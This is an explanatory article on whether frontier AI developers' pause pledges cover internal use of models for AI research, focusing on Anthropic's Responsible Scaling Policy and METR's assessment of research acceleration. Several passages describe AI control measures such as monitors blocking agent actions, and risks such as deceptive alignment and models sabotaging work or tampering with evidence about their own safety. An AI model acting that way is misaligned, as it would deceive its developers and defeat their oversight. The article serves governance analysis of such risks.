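# Do AI developers' pause pledges cover their own internal use of models for AI research?

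## What is internal use of a model, and why would faster AI research begin there?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. These companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities the developer tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. Some frameworks, and some essays and statements by executives, contain a pause pledge, a public statement that the developer will stop or delay training, using or releasing a model under stated conditions.

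A developer's own staff use a new model before any customer does, and a good part of their work is research on the next model. If AI speeds up AI research, the speed-up will start there, with models the public has never used. Many of the companies' promises are tied to a model's release, which outsiders can see, and this raises the question of whether a pause pledge also covers a company's internal use of its models.

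### From training to release

A developer first trains the model, starting with pre-training. The developer passes a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until the network predicts such data well. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program or a person can check, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

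The developer then tests the model by scoring it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers, and probing it for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. Tests can cause harm themselves. OpenAI said that agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) in one of its tests were probably responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

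Internal use, or internal deployment, begins when the developer's own staff or agents use the model for real work. Testing produces evidence about the model, while internal use produces work that people rely on, such as code that goes into the company's systems. Access can widen gradually, from one team to the whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, recorded the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment, counts that date among its most useful facts, because an unreleased model has no launch date to go by.

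External deployment, or release, means making the model available to people outside the developer. In a limited release, only a few partners or selected customers get access, while in a public release anyone can sign up.

Real models follow this order loosely. Testing continues after staff start using a model, and a developer may train it further at any point. Some models never leave the company. METR found an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company had never released, and three newer ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively, and all three were still unreleased when METR published in November.

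A framework can attach duties to any of these points. Duties usually take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of ability described in the framework. The developer defines an AI research threshold by how far a model can automate or speed up AI research and development. Most of the duties are safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as monitoring, access limits, isolation from other systems, and protection of the weights against theft. To show that the safeguards suffice, a developer may write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a given activity with the model is acceptably safe. It may also publish a risk report, which assesses the risks its models pose and can cover models that only its staff use.

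Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives Anthropic's own figures on how it monitored its internal use of models in August 2026. About 30,000 agents were running at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out. Over the month, it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

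### How a model speeds up work on its successor

AI research runs in a cycle. People come up with an idea for a better training method or data set, turn it into code, run the code as an experiment on the company's chips, and use the result to choose what to try next. The ideas that work go into the next large training run. A capable model can help with every step, though so far it helps most with the code.

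Faster coding then changes which experiments people run. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now test many more ideas with AI's help. Models also do some of the work of training other models, and staff described early signs of greater autonomy in that work. Once the successor is ready, it replaces the older model as the assistant, and the cycle repeats with better help.

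Recursive self-improvement carries this loop further, with AI systems building better successors, which in turn build better ones, as human involvement shrinks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes it from using AI to help human developers. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might become "capable of it in the near future" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his essay calls for a law requiring developers to assess risk each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release.

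How much does faster coding buy? Less than the volume of code suggests, because researchers also read, argue, plan and wait. METR (2026) published a note in July, by its researcher Thomas Kwa, that puts numbers on this. Suppose that before AI a researcher spent half of the working day on code, and that AI has since multiplied the code output by eight. Kwa's simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

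$$R = C^{\beta} N^{1-\beta}$$

Here R is research output, C is code, N is all other work, and β is the share of time that went to code, 0.5 in this case. Under this formula, faster coding doesn't change the best way to divide the day, so N stays the same. C rises eightfold, which multiplies R by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A more general family of formulas gives 2.75 to 2.91, or 2.33 to 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code.

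These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that a line of new code is as useful as a line of old code, and AI-written code may be longer for the same work. A reader who commented on the note on the forum LessWrong pointed to the opposite extreme, where code and other work must grow in strict proportion. In that case, even if writing code took no time, a researcher's total output and code output could at most double. An eightfold rise in code would then have to include a lot of code that adds little. The note includes a warning that the conclusion is Kwa's own and that others at METR disagree.

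A company has good reason to use its best model for AI research before selling it. The staff are already in place, while a release requires protection against misuse by outside users and enough chips to serve them. A better training method also improves every later model, which a single sale does not. Amodei assumes companies use their models this way when he argues for a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a model to make future models more capable. He argues that even a short delay would keep developers from immediately using a new model to work on the next generation.

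Competition is another reason to expect faster AI research to begin inside the companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's decision to keep the causes of its speed-up secret, saying they are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also gave the plainest reason to look for any acceleration inside the companies, which is that most of the research happens there.

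### How much of the work AI already does

Most figures on this are the companies' own reports about themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a share of the code's text, so it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

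Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to addressing that question. It grades pieces of research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does the work fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while humans oversee it. Business Today reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic acknowledges that using its own models to make the ratings is a weakness, and there is not yet a common method that would let outsiders compare the 26% with another company's figure.

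In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

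### METR's estimate and Anthropic's own

A company could hand most of its research tasks to AI and still produce better models no faster than before, and asking staff does not settle whether it has sped up. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, where Anthropic employees voted with emoji, users of the most capable internal model put themselves at about 12 times their unaided productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already faulted a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, citing its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

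For the November assessment, METR looked at the models instead. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, data on computing power and interviews with researchers. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

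The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they added that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. All of this concerns well-specified tasks with checkable results, and it is much less clear how far the gain carries over to open-ended work.

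METR then asked how much of the gain came from AI. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used for training. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. By October 2026, METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on the share.

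Anthropic's public statements over the same months had been more modest. In its August risk report, the company said AI had markedly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

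In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that comes with a release, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged.

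The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 1.9 figure covers the whole acceleration, whatever its cause, while Anthropic's September finding covers only the part that AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributes about 0.7, which makes the pace due to AI about 1.7 times the old one, or less than double. But the same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the two ends of METR's interval, so METR's data cannot rule out that AI alone had already doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the assessment with Anthropic's framework and thought the company had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised Anthropic's own analysis.

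METR lists reasons why it may be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look steeper than it is, and the index favours tasks that are easy to verify. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation of research could push them higher. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it does not trust this conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks.

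## What must a pledge say in order to bind internal use?

A company can keep a strict pause pledge to the letter while its own researchers go on using the very model that prompted it. Six questions show whether a given text leaves room for that:

1. What triggers the duty? It could be a capability threshold, an incident, or simply the completion of a new frontier model.
2. What must stop? The options are training, internal use for AI research, all internal use, and release.
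3. When does the duty start? It could start before training, at the end of training, before staff get access, or just before release.
4. What is exempt?
5. Who decides whether the conditions hold?
6. May the company waive the duty or rewrite it?

A pledge covers internal research use only if its trigger applies to models that nobody outside the company has seen, the pause includes research use, and the duty to pause starts before staff get access. How much the pledge restricts the developer in practice then depends on its exemptions, who makes the decisions, and the rules for changing it.

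METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The frameworks differ a good deal, including in which capabilities trigger their commitments. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list the ability to do AI research among the dangers they track. In the version METR surveyed, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a Meta model that doubled the pace of Meta's own research would not have crossed a threshold for that reason alone. A threshold also has no effect until someone measures the model against it, so a company that tests only before release may learn months late that its staff have been using a model above the threshold.

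*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, recommends that companies at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR's later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might put this in writing. METR drafted it around the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, and warns that it does not consider the example sufficient to make the risks acceptable. The developer in the example runs quick tests at set points, such as before it gives new teams access to the model and before the model runs "significant internal operations". Its full risk assessment is due before the model goes on the market, or earlier if the model's abilities change materially.

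Qualifiers such as "widespread" and "significant" can determine whether a pledge covers a particular internal use. If a company first gives a new model to fifty researchers, that is hardly widespread use, but their work may speed up the next model. SB 53 has a similar qualifier in its provision on how a company reviews risk before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally.

The usual exemption is a safety exemption, which lets work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend), safety or security continue while other research is paused. The line is hard to draw because one experiment can serve both purposes. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes the model both easier to control and more useful. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself in the waiting period it announced in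 November 2026.

The companies also make most of the decisions themselves. At OpenAI, according to METR's survey, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves it to its board or a risk committee. The people who judge whether a pause is necessary are therefore often also responsible for the product schedule.

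All twelve companies provide for updating their frameworks, but fewer promise to halt anything. Updates are reasonable because tests improve and new risks appear, but they also let a company loosen a duty just when it becomes a burden. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reserves the right to raise its thresholds if evidence emerges that more capable models are safe. Its board must approve the change, with advice from outside experts.

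### Halting deployment and halting development

By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six do both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Naver, Amazon and xAI set conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for halting development, and Cohere for neither. In its March 2025 edition, METR counted eight companies for deployment and seven for development, without xAI and Nvidia.

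A halt to deployment keeps a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, for example to get help with a weapon, until the company can prevent that misuse. A halt to development addresses dangers that exist before outsiders have access. Further training makes the weights more valuable to a thief, which is a problem if the company cannot protect them. METR adds that some faults can only be found and corrected during training, such as deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals while it pursues others.

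Neither kind of halt necessarily stops a researcher from using the model to help build the next one. In many texts, "deployment" means release. G42, for example, defines its deployment safeguards as measures for products deployed externally. OpenAI's definition also covers significant agents that only its own staff use. But even a definition that covers internal use may not be enough, because many deployment safeguards are designed to prevent misuse. A company can train its model to refuse questions about weapons and can monitor users for abuse. Once those safeguards work, the company has met its condition and can go on using the model to write training code for the next one.

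A halt to development fails to cover research use for a different reason, because using a model is different from developing it. Suppose a company stops training Model A because the model has crossed a threshold. Staff can still use the existing weights to write code, analyse experiments and prepare data for Model B. A stricter pledge would also forbid the company to train any model as capable as Model A. That would block the large training run for Model B, but staff could still use Model A to work out how best to train Model B, so the company would have a better method when the pause ended.

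The Straits Times reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The company could have done any one of these without the others. Putting off pre-training does not by itself limit what staff may do with models they already have.

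A drafter can cover internal use by listing use separately from development and deployment. The August 2025 draft of METR's example framework opened with risks from "advanced model development and deployment". The November draft changed this to risks from "developing, making available, and using advanced models". The EU's Code of Practice also lists use separately.

There is also a practical reason for a separate duty. METR pointed out in its January 2025 post that a company that stops using a model internally ends the risks of that use. If a company only stops training, the existing weights can still be stolen.

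### An example: ninety days between training and release

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0. Its staff start using the model for AI research on day 1, and the company releases it on day 90. The model doubles the speed of their research. The company's pause pledge applies only at release.

On day 90 the company checks its safeguards, finds them adequate and releases the model. It has kept its pledge. But from day 1 to day 90 its researchers did 178 days' worth of work in 89 days, so they gained 89 extra days' worth of progress before the pledge applied at all. In general the extra progress is

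$$E = (s - 1)(R - U)$$

where s is the speed of research as a multiple of normal speed, R is the day of release and U is the day research use begins.

If the pledge instead applies before research use, staff may not use the model for AI research until the company has shown that its safeguards are sufficient.

| Pledge | Research use begins | Research done by day 90, in normal days | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
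| Applies only at release | Day 1 | 179 | 89 |
| Applies before research use; safeguards ready on day 31 | Day 31 | 149 | 59 |
| Applies before research use; safeguards not ready by day 90 | Not yet | 90 | 0 |

The earlier duty delays research only when the safeguards take time to put in place. If the company decides on day 1 that its existing safeguards are good enough, its staff start at once and gain the full 89 days. So the result also depends on who judges the safeguards and by what standard.

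A release-only pledge can lengthen the gap. Suppose the company finds on day 90 that its safeguards are inadequate and, as promised, holds the model back until day 150. If staff keep using it, the extra progress grows from 89 days to 149. The delay better protects the public from misuse, but each day of it adds to the company's research lead.

Halting development would not help much either. The company might hold off starting the successor's training run until day 90, but in the meantime its researchers could work at double speed on methods and small experiments.

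The 90-day gap is realistic. According to dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic's Model 2 was still unreleased at least 97 days after its training ended. The assumption that speed doubles is much less certain. METR's staff also thought 1.3 or 3 times the normal speed was possible, which would give about 27 or 178 extra days, respectively, in the example.

METR's baseline for "normal" was Anthropic's own earlier pace, but a pledge about one new model can only remove what that model adds, because staff would go back to the previous model, which also helps. If the old model made research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, then the new model adds about 45 days of progress over the 89 days. The formula also assumes that all research speeds up evenly, though some of it has to wait for long training runs and scarce chips.

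### Three senses of "bind"

People who ask whether a pledge binds a company may be asking about coverage, compliance or enforcement. Coverage is whether the pledge's words apply to the act in question. Compliance is whether the company does what the words require. Enforcement is whether someone outside the company can make it comply or penalise it if it doesn't.

Anyone can read a pledge's text to judge whether it covers internal use. Judging whether the developer complied requires knowing what happened inside the company, such as the day staff first used a model. Whether anyone can enforce the pledge depends on the powers of courts, regulators or contract partners.

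In the invented example, the company complied fully with a pledge that did not cover the 89 days. A company can also write a rule against early research use and quietly ignore it, or stop work that no pledge required it to stop. Amodei said that Anthropic's delay to pre-training did not follow a safety or security incident and that the company chose it proactively. The delay is evidence of what the company was willing to do that autumn, but only weak evidence that a written duty would make it do the same later.

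Legal liability for false statements does not make a pause pledge enforceable. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and takes this as a reason to believe the delay was real, since a false statement there carries legal risk. That risk gives the company a reason to describe the delay truthfully, but it doesn't give anyone the power to demand a delay. SB 53 goes further by requiring a company to follow its own framework, though it can enforce only what the company chose to write.

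Anthropic's waiting period restricts internal research use of each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. For the first 14 days after training, the company will not use such a model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and attacks it as far too weak. The end of training triggers the rule, so no one has to show that the model is dangerous. Staff may still use the model for other work, and alignment, security and safety research is exempt. Anthropic decides which models count and which research is exempt. As for waiving the rule, Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments, although Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company hopes "to formalize"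 them over time.

The rule therefore covers internal research use for two weeks. At the start of December 2026, it was too new to have a record of compliance, and because it is a voluntary experiment, no outsider can enforce it. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that breaks the rules could endanger the public. He wants a law that would let regulators block a training run, a release or an internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

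## What does Anthropic's policy require before its own staff use a new Claude model?

Anthropic's main framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised eight times since. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It does not require Anthropic to finish any particular test, or accept any written safety argument, before its staff start using a new model. The company promises to publish a risk analysis of some internal models once they are in use, and to delay development and deployment in two situations that depend on its competitors. The 14-day waiting period is a separate voluntary measure.

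Earlier versions contained a much firmer promise to stop.

### The promise to stop, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a numbered scale on which more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment lasted through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

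Because the promise covered training, it applied to models that no customer had seen. But it did not always require the company to stop. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025), if the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. This could allow staff to keep using a model under temporary measures.

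Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, had a separate rule for internal use of models that needed ASL-3 protection. It required a combination of access controls and monitoring, while general release required safeguards that could withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break them. The internal measures targeted misuse and did not limit AI research.

Anthropic scheduled its full assessments by progress in training, not by when staff got access. Version 2.0 of its policy called for one after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements to a trained model, up from three months previously. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests under the first version three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.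 It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They are small, and the public knows about them because Anthropic reviewed itself and published the result.

### How the AI research threshold changed

The first version of the policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, but none for AI research. In version 2.0, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and reduced the replication threshold to a checkpoint that prompted more testing.

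| Version | AI research threshold | What reaching it required |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Lower level: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: AI can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Lower level: ASL-3 security and an argued case about misalignment. Upper level: safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
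| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Disclosure in risk reports; delay only in scenarios that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, defined as faster growth in AI capabilities and not as higher staff productivity | Unchanged |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Unchanged |

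The argued case in the second row was a kind of safety case, in which Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model that pursued goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The security rule for the lower level was weaker than it may appear, because version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

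Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, including a review by METR, although it had determined that the model was below the threshold that would require such a report. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold either, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore prepared a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 as well. It published the report on 10 February, shortly after the model's launch, so the public could not have read the argument before staff or customers used the model.

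Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme. The new one dropped the lower level, along with the rule that would have taken effect once AI could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

The doubling in the current threshold refers to the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At twice that rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

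To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI's help kept it at the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace is not strong evidence of that. The weakness of this rule is that AI's contribution could keep growing while the slowdown from other causes levels off, and Anthropic would then cross the threshold with little warning.

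On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's stock market filing, which bases the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

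Anthropic may have been late to declare that its models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, almost four months before Anthropic's declaration. In an earlier filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration right away and might miss one again. Testing can't easily fix this, because by August Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning that they no longer registered further gains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

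System cards come out with a model's release, so they do not fill the gap before internal use. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its policy, according to hugobowne's online digest *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. In the September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic still saw no doubling of the kind its policy describes.

### What replaced the old promise

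Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, a developer make a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The developer should also show that nobody inside the company, including its chief executive, could use internal tools to cause catastrophic harm, and that its models are unlikely to do so by themselves.

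Anthropic calls these recommendations its "north star" but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, examine its models' behaviour systematically, improve its testing of safeguards, and publish risk reports. Several of these measures would make internal research use safer, but none has to be complete before that use begins.

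Anthropic lists its goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades itself on them, but they are "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that would match everything found by participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It delivered on a public goal, though one that concerned misuse. A roadmap like this can push the company to finish useful work without giving it a reason to stop using a model.

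The risk reports cover more of what happens inside the company. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explaining why it believes the benefits justify that risk. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep to it or to record any noteworthy departure. The February 2026 report, for example, has sections on automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on monitoring of proposed changes to the company's code. A risk report therefore gives Anthropic a modest duty to maintain the internal safeguards it describes, although Anthropic chooses which ones to include.

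### When Anthropic would delay

The promises to delay are now in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". They concern highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the AI research threshold.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has developed such a model or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

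In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed the competitors' safety measures, and delay until it can. Under a third commitment, if a competitor has introduced a single safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

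The first kind of delay can last only as long as Anthropic has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold and its nearest rival is a year behind. Anthropic must hold back until it has its safety argument. But if it still has none after ten months and the rival is about to catch up, the significant lead is gone and Anthropic may go ahead.

This explains why Anthropic could declare in November that it had met the threshold without triggering a pause. The first half of the leading scenario may well hold, since Anthropic expects its future models to cross the threshold. But the scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI had announced two months before Anthropic's declaration that it had an automated research intern. The second scenario requires strong evidence about the safety of every close competitor, which Anthropic probably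 does not have either. Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

The definition of "highly capable" applies to individual models, whereas the November determination rests on future models and the overall pace. Anthropic could therefore maintain, without contradiction, that it has met the threshold and that no existing model is highly capable. If so, even the requirement of outside review for a heavily redacted risk report might not apply yet.

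Outside these scenarios, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Amodei made a broader statement in November, writing that he believes AI can be built safely but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This would cover internal research as well as release, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

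### What happens when staff get a new model

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with lasting, catastrophic effects. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first with systems used extensively inside AI companies, because those systems could influence the training of their successors and tamper with evidence about their own safety.

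Risk reports therefore cover some models that only staff use. Anthropic must include an internal model if it determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model that makes human researchers twice as fast might not fit that description, because humans are still involved. Anthropic would then have to decide whether the model's risks significantly exceeded those of models in earlier reports.

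Between regular reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" with significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has already publicly analysed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff begin using a model on day 1 and Anthropic makes the determination on day 40, the analysis is due on day 70, and staff may use the model for AI research in the meantime.

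Anthropic has made this kind of disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company revealed on 14 August that it had built Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model known until then. Training had ended in July, so the public learned of Model 2 between two and about six weeks later. A system card would have come much later, since Model 2 was still unreleased in November. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. He found that Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it did not have to, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst.

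The policy is much less clear about what happens before staff get access. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. Since the policy elsewhere refers to "internally deployed" models, this duty could cover decisions to give staff access, but the policy sets no list of tests or minimum standard for them. When Anthropic gives staff access to a model between two risk reports, and the model is one the reports must cover, the next report must explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable, so the detailed review happens after staff have access.

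Anthropic does apply some check in practice. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's November essay, says the company will use new models for safety and security research during the waiting period once it has confirmed they are safe to use internally. Anthropic has also begun to require that staff train and run its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Neither measure is in version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic wrote months earlier. Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess risk when internal use begins, so it would be stricter on this point than Anthropic's policy.

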